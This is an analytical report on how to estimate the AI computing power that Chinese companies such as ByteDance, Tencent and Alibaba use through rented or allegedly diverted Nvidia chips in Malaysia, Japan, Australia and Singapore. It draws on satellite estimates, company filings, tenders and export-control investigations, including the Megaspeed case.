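Epoch AI usually narrows down the type of chip at a site by looking at who owns it. It knows roughly which chips Google or Microsoft bought in each quarter, and it assumes they went into service a quarter later. At Nusajaya it has no owner to work from, so it can use only the dates when chips became available. The missing name affects both the chip estimate and the assignment of the site's computing power to a country.

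Nusajaya may be the cluster that SemiAnalysis described. ByteDance and Oracle are DayOne's two largest customers, and both accounts concern very large sites in the same region. But SemiAnalysis expected 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026, while Epoch AI put Nusajaya at 240 megawatts at that point. The SemiAnalysis figure could cover several sites, or construction could have been slower than expected. Epoch AI also leaves out three older buildings on the campus. Adding 584,000 H100e from one account to 850,000 from the other could count the same halls twice.

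### Aolani's chips, forwards and backwards

Starting from the reported chips, the calculation is short. At 2.5 H100e per chip, 36,000 B200s equal about 90,000 H100e, or about 82,000 by the ratio of TPP figures. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 1,200 watts in these racks, so the IT power is

36,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.74 ≈ 75 MW

The whole site would draw about 105 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.4.

Aolani's public figures are close to this. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that it had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026. That would run about 38,000 B200s if it is IT power, but only about 27,000 if it is the power of the whole site. Xinhua does not specify which, and the difference is about as large as the gap between the Journal's 36,000 chips and the 26,000 that Aolani's later release implies.

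Suppose an analyst has never heard of Aolani and has only images of a building that actually uses 75 megawatts. With Epoch AI's usual error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the analyst could estimate anything from about 54 to 105 megawatts based on the cooling equipment. The analyst would also have to guess which chip the building uses.

| Estimated IT power | If H100s | If B200s | If B300s |
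|---|---|---|---|
| 54 MW | 37,000 H100e | 65,000 H100e | 70,000 H100e |
| 75 MW | 51,000 H100e | 90,000 H100e | 98,000 H100e |
| 105 MW | 71,000 H100e | 126,000 H100e | 137,000 H100e |

The largest figure is nearly four times the smallest. Someone who knew the construction date could rule out some of the chips, and a source such as a permit would narrow the range for the power. With good information, the estimate could come close to the true 90,000.

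Better images would not reveal the customer, because the fans, generators and substation would look the same if Aolani leased the racks to an American laboratory instead of ByteDance. The building could also be hard to find, since Aolani occupies space in data centers, possibly alongside other tenants, and plans to spread its next 500 megawatts over several sites. Epoch AI warns that its database misses many sites below 100 megawatts and estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

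ByteDance is the known customer, but how it uses the chips is unclear. According to The Decoder, the company planned to use the Aolani cluster for AI research and development outside China and to serve customers around the world. It earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. An estimate that assigns chips to the home country of the user's parent company credits all 90,000 H100e to China, even if an engineer in Singapore is using them to run an app for people in Brazil.

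A tenant's name tends to come out through paperwork. The British cloud company Nscale rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway to a customer called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, which accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) identifies Spring as a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Nscale's filing for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, so someone had to connect the subsidiary to its parent. Aolani has no comparable filing, so its customer became public through people who talked to a newspaper.

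### Why monitoring China misses these clusters

Satellite methods work inside China too. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated its computing power at 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center. An analyst can look for more such sites, count their cooling units and compare the total with Chinese electricity use.

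None of that would detect the racks in Johor, because their cooling units and substations are in Malaysia. China's customs service records no chips arriving, and the commands, data and finished weights that do cross the border travel through the same cables as all other traffic.

Published counts by location have the same gap. According to Epoch AI, customs records and production data suggest that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The Malaysian clusters belong to the remaining 18 percent. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) put China's share of the machines in their dataset at 15 percent by location, but caution that many of the machines can be used remotely.

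### What the Malaysian government can see

Malaysia's government is the outsider best placed to find out who uses the data center, because the site, the power lines and the port of entry are all in Malaysia. But its rules so far concern chips that leave the country. Since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, tranships or moves American high-performance AI chips in transit through Malaysia has needed a permit, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. A rack that arrives in Johor and stays there for ByteDance's use doesn't require one.

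Malaysian records have been incomplete even for physical movements. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Most of that period was before the permit rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* describes the shipping manifests and customs declarations that investigators can use, neither of which records a rental.

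On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced plans for a law that would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wanted to know which operators and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) were behind each site, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). At the time, 55 of 117 approved projects were operating. Johari told a press conference that the purpose was to ensure that chips subject to US restrictions were imported for domestic use and not for re-export, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

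Comparing the number of chips an operator imports with the power it draws is a sensible way to look for smuggling. If an operator imported 36,000 B200s but drew only 10 megawatts, some of the chips may have been diverted. A cluster rented to ByteDance would pass this test, because the chips would be where the operator said they were and would use the expected amount of electricity.

Power is a rough check even for that purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, it is virtually impossible to get an accurate chip count from electricity use alone, since chips rarely draw exactly their rated power and the rest of the equipment varies. Chips can also sit uninstalled for months after import. Tom's Hardware adds that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect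 sites.

The Aolani cluster would be easy to overlook in national grid figures. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), and a 105-megawatt site would be less than half of one percent of that. The utility could still see the site's demand on its meter, but the name on the electricity bill may be that of a landlord that rents to Aolani.

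The plan partly covers customers, and the government had not decided how far that coverage would extend. Tom's Hardware lists hyperscale customers among the parties whose identities operators would have to disclose. In a written reply later in November, Johari said the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China, and that it would collect customer information on an ongoing basis under the new requirements. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that he also said the disclosure rule would apply only to chips under US export controls. The Digital Ministry expected to put a bill to Parliament in 2027.

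The government therefore intends to ask about customers, but no law yet defines who counts as one. If the definition covers only the company that leases the hall, the customer reported for the 36,000 chips would be Aolani. ByteDance would be named if the definition also covered the company using the chips and the people filling in the form knew who that was.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) that many data center operators only provide the physical infrastructure and may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. YTL Power, which has data centers in Johor, described its service as space, power, cooling and connectivity. Confidentiality agreements bind most operators that do know who the users are. A neocloud such as Aolani has to know which company it bills, so a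 rule that covered only data center operators would miss the companies that know who the customers are.

Malaysian officials also lacked some information about the chips' owners. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that since November 2026 the United States has required a license for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, with an exception for some American companies. Washington therefore probably has the names of many future buyers. On December 1 Johari told Parliament that he had asked the Americans for a list of buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

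## Tencent in Osaka and Sydney: what company filings and tenders reveal

ByteDance's suppliers in Malaysia publish little about their contracts, but Datasection, a company in Tokyo, has published much more about a similar arrangement. Datasection sold data analysis for marketing before it moved into AI data centers. It trades on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, so it announces its large purchases and orders to investors. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the customer behind its two biggest contracts was Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging app WeChat.

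### The two orders

In July 2025 Datasection agreed to buy 625 servers with 5,000 B200s from Giga Computing, a Taiwanese server maker, for a planned data center in Osaka prefecture. Six days later it announced that it had already signed a contract to rent them out. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025), the contract brings in about $135 million a year for three years, or $406 million in total, and Datasection can extend it by two years. That is $3.09 per chip per hour. The servers cost $272 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed by ServerNews, so three years of rent would come to about one and a half times the cost of the servers.

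The Sydney order followed on October 3, for 10,000 B200s in 1,250 servers. In its notice of the order, *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025), Datasection describes the customer and sales route as the same as in the first order. The Financial Times valued the contract at $800 million. In December Datasection switched the site to the newer B300, at a cost of $521 million for the first 10,000 chips, and signed the contract again. According to Datasection (2025), the customer would also pay extra for a cluster "dedicated exclusively to the Customer". An analyst who knew the customer's name could therefore attribute all of the cluster's chips to that customer, which is impossible for the Jakarta cluster that INF Tech shares with others.

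### Who contracts with whom

Datasection sells computing time to NowNaw Japan, a small Tokyo company that builds and runs cloud systems. NowNaw resells it, so Datasection has no direct contract with the user of its chips. NowNaw was founded in October 2022 and has capital of ¥10 million, about $70,000. Its representative director, Reika Omi, owns 90 percent of the company. NowNaw also develops the software that Datasection uses to run large clusters.

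| Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|
| Taiwanese manufacturers sell Nvidia servers to Datasection | Disclosed by Datasection |
| Datasection sells computing time to NowNaw | Disclosed by Datasection |
| NowNaw supplies one of the world's largest cloud companies | Disclosed by Datasection, without the name |
| The same customer is behind Osaka and Sydney | Disclosed by Datasection |
| That customer is Tencent | Reported from unnamed sources |
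| Tencent trains its models on these chips | Inferred |

The Financial Times cited "people familiar with the matter" when it named Tencent as Datasection's customer, in a passage quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. Barron's cited one such person. The two publications may have spoken to the same people, so their reports are not necessarily independent. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. Datasection's description of its customer would also fit Alibaba or a large American cloud company, although an American company would have less reason to rent through a small intermediary.

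The last link is an inference because the sources said only that Tencent, like Alibaba and ByteDance, trains models abroad, according to 世界新聞網's *英媒揭騰訊向日企砸逾12億美元 繞道使用輝達頂尖AI晶片*.

The notices contain chip counts, prices and dates because shareholders need them to judge what the company will earn. Listed companies in Japan have to announce events that could move their share price, and an order worth $135 million a year clearly qualified for a firm as small as Datasection. Investors would also have liked the end customer's name, since it affects the risk that the US government might end the contract. The July notice gives the address, capital and main shareholder of NowNaw, Datasection's legal counterparty, but has only one sentence about the end customer, which says that Datasection is withholding the name at the customer's request and because of confidentiality obligations.

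Filings are more useful for identifying owners. Datasection's 2026 notice of a change among its largest shareholders, *主要株主及び主要株主である筆頭株主の異動に関するお知らせ*, names First Plus Financial Holdings of Singapore and the company that votes First Plus's shares.

### Chips ordered and chips installed

Press reports in December 2025 said Tencent was already using B200s near Osaka. Datasection had announced in August that "a portion" of the 625 servers had arrived. It disclosed the size of that portion nine months later in *固定資産（NVIDIA 製 B300 を搭載した GPU サーバー）の取得に関するお知らせ* (2026), a notice about buying B300 servers. Datasection had acquired 48 of the 625 servers, holding 384 chips, and meant to use them in a different project. Counting the full order would have given about 12,500 H100e for Osaka, but the delivered servers amounted to less than 1,000.

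Datasection also moved the site from Osaka to Inzai, near Tokyo, because the customer wanted shorter delays between sending data and getting a response. Delay matters little for training, so this request suggests that the customer wanted the chips at least partly for answering users. Inzai is farther from China than Osaka, so the customer may have wanted to serve people around Tokyo or to connect to equipment it already had there. The customer also asked for stronger chips, and Datasection ordered 5,080 B300s for $325 million, to start running in stages between May and July 2026.

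If so few of the Osaka servers had arrived, the customer probably did most of its computing elsewhere in late 2025. Datasection's *（開示事項の経過）大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025) describes another order through NowNaw, signed in mid-September and announced on December 1, which ran on an unnamed partner's servers. The notice does not give their location. The order was worth about $25.8 million for October alone. At $3.09 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 11,000 B200s, more than twice the Osaka order. The real number was probably lower, since a six-month lease usually costs more per hour than a three-year one. These chips are missing from any count based on the two named sites, and outsiders can't assign them to a country by location or by owner.

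The two planned sites, with 5,080 B300s in Inzai and 10,000 in Sydney, would come to about 51,000 H100e, or 5 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for remote access, but both ran late. In April 2026 Datasection blamed slow deliveries of materials and equipment for delays in Sydney, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. On November 16 it cut its sales forecast for the year to March 2027 from ¥162.2 billion (about $1 billion) to ¥17.3 billion. 日本時事新聞's *データセクション、売上高予想を1622億円から173億円に下げ 最終赤字15億円へ* (2026) attributes the cut to the termination of a large order and to delays at data centers in Japan and abroad. The new forecast is little more than the ¥15.9 billion that Datasection had expected from Inzai alone, so most of the 15,080 chips were probably not earning money for most of the year.

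Datasection almost certainly lost the order before the US rule on remote access became public. BIS announced the rule on the same date, but Tokyo is 14 hours ahead of Washington in November. 聯合新聞網's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*, a Taiwanese report, links the lost business to a Chinese customer and treats Datasection as the first major casualty of the wider controls. The parties may have seen the rule coming, though this is a guess. According to ServerNews, Datasection could cancel its agreements if the United States changed its rules on China. It is also a guess that the lost order was Tencent's, because Datasection had other projects in its forecast, including a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok.

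### What Japan and Australia could find out

Barron's described the arrangement as the first of its kind in a trusted US ally, according to 聯合新聞網's *騰訊遠端從日商取得Blackwell算力 技鋼和英業達是伺服器供應商*. The alliance helps officials more by giving them companies to question than by letting them see more of the computing. Datasection and NowNaw are Japanese companies with offices in Tokyo, so the Japanese government could approach either of them about the customer. Malaysia, by comparison, has to deal with Aolani, whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Australia is in between, because the Sydney chips are on its territory but the companies that signed the contracts are in Japan, so Canberra would probably need their cooperation or Tokyo's.

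The public account of what officials knew comes from Datasection and mostly concerns US officials. The company told the Financial Times that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. Even if that is right, officials can approve a sale to a Japanese buyer without knowing who will rent the chips. Datasection also said it was taking steps to stay outside certain Japanese laws, including one on foreign exchange. This is probably the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which is also the basis of Japan's export controls. The company had evidently considered whether Japanese controls might apply, but its statement does not establish that officials in Tokyo or Canberra knew Tencent was the customer.

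Some Japanese banks may have known or guessed that Tencent was Datasection's customer before the public read it in a newspaper. Barron's source said that Datasection could not get loans from the major banks because Tencent might bring regulatory and reputational trouble, and that it raised money by selling warrants, or rights to buy new shares, to First Plus.

Japan and Australia are not among the five countries for which BIS tightened chip shipments in November 2026, but BIS's limits on renting to Chinese firms apply in both, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

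### Tenders from Chinese state bodies

Chinese universities and state institutes often publish tenders for their purchases, which name the buyer. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 such documents from public databases and found at least eleven state-linked bodies that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Four of them named Amazon as their cloud provider, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to servers running Nvidia A100s and H100s.

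These documents are almost the reverse of Datasection's filings. The user itself discloses its name and the price, but the documents usually omit the chips' location and the number of hours. Some tenders show only that an organization wanted a service, so an analyst needs the notice of award to tell whether it bought one.

The sums in these tenders are tiny. At Datasection's price, $28,000 would rent one chip for about a year, so even a hundred purchases of that size would not change a national estimate. But the tenders are firm evidence that state institutions, and not only private technology companies, were looking for restricted chips through the cloud. Private companies such as Tencent have no general duty to publish their purchases this way, so searching tenders misses the customers who matter most to the total.

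### Tencent's lease from Oracle

The largest deal linked to Tencent is the least documented. On September 30, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed earlier that year to lease about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years, at several data centers in Southeast Asia. The lease was worth about $7 billion, with about 30 percent due in advance. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company answered its questions, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026).

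The report did not specify the chip, the countries or the start date. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* used the price to narrow down which chip it might be. Seven billion dollars over five years comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, roughly half of what Datasection charges for a B200. Tom's Hardware concluded that the price better fits the older generation that includes the H100 and H200, but cautioned that the chips might not be Nvidia's. If they were H100s, the lease would add 100,000 H100e. If they were B200s bought at a steep discount, it would add up to 250,000.

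Oracle received $11.4 billion in customer prepayments between June and August 2026 but named none of the customers. Tencent's advance of about $2.1 billion could easily be part of that sum, but Oracle's accounts don't confirm it. A $135 million annual contract was a major event for Datasection, whereas Oracle had added $67 billion of AI contracts in a single quarter. Stock-exchange filings are therefore most useful for tracking small providers, because a very large one can take on a lease several times the size of Datasection's without announcing it.

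Five weeks after the first report, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the lease after US officials raised concerns. The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* attributes that claim to two people familiar with the matter. Officials in Tencent's home province, Guangdong, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report either.

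| | Datasection | Chinese tenders | Oracle lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Tencent, from unnamed sources | Named by the buyer | Tencent, from unnamed sources |
| Chips | Model and number, from the company | Model in some cases | About 100,000, model unknown |
| Site | Named, except for the further order | Usually not given | Southeast Asia |
| Later history | Late, with one large order terminated | Small purchases | Reportedly canceled |

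An estimate made in October 2026 could reasonably have included the Oracle lease, with a wide range of uncertainty. By mid-November the best figure for the lease was probably zero, although Tencent may have used some of the chips in between.

The strongest evidence that Tencent trained on rented chips comes from its own executives. On November 18, two days after BIS announced its rule, the company's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the restrictions would affect training and likely slow its next model. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected little harm to the cloud business, which mainly answers users' requests and could do so on a small number of Chinese chips (*The Straits Times*, "Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue," 2026). These remarks suggest that Tencent did much of its training offshore, but they don't include the number of chips or connect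 the training to Inzai, Sydney or Oracle.

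## Megaspeed: a chip buyer whose customers and ownership are disputed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. US authorities suspect that it diverted chips to China, which the company denies. The doubts about Megaspeed therefore concern where the chips are as well as who uses them, unlike the doubts about ByteDance's and Tencent's clusters. Chips in Malaysia or Indonesia that Megaspeed rented to Chinese firms belong in a count of China's compute by user but not by location, while any chips moved to China belong in both counts.

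### Who owns and runs Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. It was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and renamed Megaspeed in March 2023, according to *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, a Headtopics rewrite of Reuters reporting. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, Huang's company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive, according to Thairath Online. Singapore filings list its current parent as Swiftdata, which was registered in October 2023.

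A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed (The Straits Times, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026).

The filings also record Huang as leaving her post as managing director in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Singapore's police later gave her a stern warning for deliberately supplying false information to play down her role, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. A corporate register is good evidence of who holds a company's shares and sits on its board, but for nearly two years this one was poor evidence of who ran Megaspeed. A count of computing power by owner has to follow the register, which leads to Tan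 and therefore to Singapore. No public document shows that he holds the shares for anyone else.

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that US authorities had concluded Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this and Reuters could not verify it, according to a report carried by Hindustan Times. The US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The allegation is not direct evidence of where the chips are.

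### How many chips it bought

Published totals for Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mainly because they measure different things. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, the October 2025 New York Times article that drew wide attention to the company, gave a figure of roughly $2 billion, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Thairath Online reports a higher figure based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwell chips. That is about $34,000 per unit, a plausible price for one chip but far too low for a server.

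The largest total for Megaspeed's deals, $13.3 billion, comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed, covering 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), that figure includes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions. The hardware orders are therefore more useful for estimating computing power. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded some of its largest orders with Aivres, the California server maker that also supplied the Jakarta cluster.

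| Speedmatrix order | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 | 8,700 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | about $199 million | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 "modules" | $804 million | 17,900 | 61,000 |

The chip counts assume eight chips to a server and 72 to a module. At $3.2 million each, the modules cost about as much as Indosat's 72-chip racks in Jakarta. The five orders total about 70,000 chips, or about 113,000 H100e, and $2.4 billion, which is less than a fifth of the headline total. Reuters could not establish which transactions the parties had completed. Adding these 70,000 chips to the 136,000 in the customs data would risk double counting, because the customs data should already include any that arrived in Malaysia.

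### Alibaba's money

In November 2026, Reuters reported that Singapore business filings showed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, financing Speedmatrix. Records that The Straits Times obtained show that, as security for the financing, Speedmatrix pledged to Apex its intellectual property and specified computer and network equipment in case Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The agreement was dated June 18, 2024, and the pledge was still active on November 11, 2026.

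A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and took a pledge over some of their assets in return. The same person called such prepayments common between data-center firms and their customers, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. In May 2026 the short-seller Culper Research had alleged that Alibaba used Apex to fund Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its claim needed independent support. The register supports the link between the companies, but not the billions of dollars said to have been paid.

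The pledge proves that an Alibaba company had a financial claim on equipment owned by a Megaspeed subsidiary. This is more consistent with Alibaba renting the equipment than buying it, because Alibaba would not have needed a pledge over machines it owned. The pledge does not show how many chips were involved, whether Alibaba's engineers used them, or where they are now. A pledge can stay on a register after the equipment is gone, because the parties usually have to file a release to remove it.

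The internal documents give more detail on Alibaba's role. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per unit, slightly more than Speedmatrix's price for a GB300 rack, so the deposits would cover roughly the whole cost of the hardware. Alibaba may in effect have paid for racks that Megaspeed then owned and rented back to it.

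Whether Megaspeed bought chips for itself or for a Chinese customer matters legally as well as for counting computing power. The 2023 US rules were meant to curb shipments of restricted chips that others acquired on behalf of Chinese firms, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026; the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). A company that buys specific racks with a Chinese customer's money is closer to that practice than a cloud company that buys chips for its own business and then finds a Chinese tenant. The documents don't settle which description fits Megaspeed, and they neither identify the end users nor show any hardware reaching China.

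They do show how easily an analyst could count the same machines twice. Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and one of Speedmatrix's orders was for 2,248 H200 servers. Another Apex agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) of capacity. A Blackwell rack of 72 chips does about 180 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres would provide exactly 44,820 petaflops, so the agreement very probably covers them. Each set of machines seems to appear once as a purchase and once as a rental.

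The two deposits of March 2025 amend the same agreement, so the 440 systems in one may be part of the 615 in the other or additional to them. If all the systems are 72-chip racks of B200s, the total is about 111,000 H100e in the first case and about 190,000 in the second.

### What the investigations have established

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked the company on site, according to Mint's summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments (*US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement and did not identify the items or rules at issue, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed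 Investigation* (2026).

Neither government has published a count of chips from that check. If it took place in Singapore, as the presence of Singaporean officers suggests, inspectors would have seen few of the machines, because shipping records on the data platform Sayari list Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as the main recipients. Megaspeed's Singapore office showed no sign of activity when The Straits Times visited in October 2025.

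Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The joint statement gives no reason. When the Times published its investigation that October, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Shilov. It now says it is cooperating with congressional investigations, has answered Washington's request for documents and follows export rules.

The listing did not end Megaspeed's access to the hardware. Speedmatrix's GB300 order dates from July 2025, and Sayari recorded an Nvidia baseboard (the circuit board that holds the chips) arriving at Speedmatrix on November 18. The hardware in either case could have come from stock a server maker already held, so Nvidia's sales records may understate what Megaspeed received.

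Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law. They found too little evidence that Huang had made false statements when buying servers, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation concerns whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's own laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so clearing Megaspeed under its own laws would not rule out a breach of American rules.

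Malaysia is in the best position to determine whether the chips left, because most of the known orders went through Speedmatrix, which leases data-center space there and can import AI chips without a permit. The trade ministry has never given Speedmatrix the export permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Chips that left before then needed no such permit, so the lack of one is weak evidence about earlier shipments. The ministry is working with customs officials to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, but the ministry had not finished checking when he said so.

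On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Officials can make that judgment without proving that any chip was diverted. The specific findings against Apex remain unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

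Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. On November 12 it announced that an American law firm would carry out a census of its chips and review its compliance. It has not disclosed how many chips it owns, which models they are, or what BIS examined in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Matching serial numbers against purchase records could show which machines are still in Southeast Asia, but the law firm would also have to examine customer accounts to learn who had been using them.

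### The rack in Shanghai

The clearest sign of diversion is a rack that nobody has publicly tied to Megaspeed's purchases. In November 2026 Bloomberg examined loan documents for a large data-center project in Shanghai. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company at the site, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Filings for another loan described a GB200 server at the same site.

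Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*. Shuoyao describes the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors an image of the Shanghai project as its largest data center, without naming the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. The image is evidence of a business interest in the site, but it does not show that Megaspeed sent chips there.

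On November 30 Gigabyte said that it had shipped the equipment to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, and that the buyer had agreed not to resell it. Gigabyte could not say what happened to the equipment afterwards, according to Headtopics' *Megaspeedの133億ドル契約、米中AI規制の抜け道と規制当局の対応* (2026). A count of chips by country that relied on Malaysian imports would place the rack's 72 chips, about 245 H100e, in the wrong country. That quantity is trivial, but the same error could affect any number of chips that left Malaysia without a record.

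### Counted once, twice or not at all

If half of the 136,000 imported units were B200s and the rest H100s or H200s, they would equal about 240,000 H100e. How to count them in an estimate of China's compute depends on what happened to them after they arrived.

| What happened to the 240,000 H100e | Location count of China | User count of China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rented them all in Southeast Asia | 0 | 240,000 |
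| Someone moved them all to China | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Customers from other countries rented them all | 0 | 0 |

The truth may be a mixture and may have changed over time. For example, a Chinese tenant could have used a server in Malaysia in 2024 that was moved to China in 2025.

An estimate such as ChinaTalk's, which adds chips inside China to chips that Chinese firms use remotely, should reach the same total whether Megaspeed's chips were rented or smuggled, as long as each chip is counted once. Double counting is hard to rule out when the two parts come from different sources. For example, a figure for remote use based on Southeast Asian import data could include all of Megaspeed's chips, while a separate figure for smuggling includes the same chips because of the allegations. The total would then include 480,000 H100e when there are at most 240,000.

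An estimate could just as easily omit Megaspeed's chips altogether. An analyst of cloud rentals might exclude the company as a suspected smuggler, while an analyst of smuggling might exclude it because prosecutors have not charged it. An error of 240,000 chips in either direction equals nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's figure for remote access. The simplest safeguard is to list Megaspeed separately and move its chips into the rental or smuggling count only as evidence of their location emerges.

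## The Gulf: chips supplied under government conditions

The United States withheld its most advanced chips from the Gulf until companies and governments had agreed on conditions, some of which cover the customers. In Southeast Asia, officials mostly began asking who used the chips after the hardware had arrived. American officials may therefore know more about who uses a cluster in Abu Dhabi than about who uses one in Johor, but they have published little of what they know.

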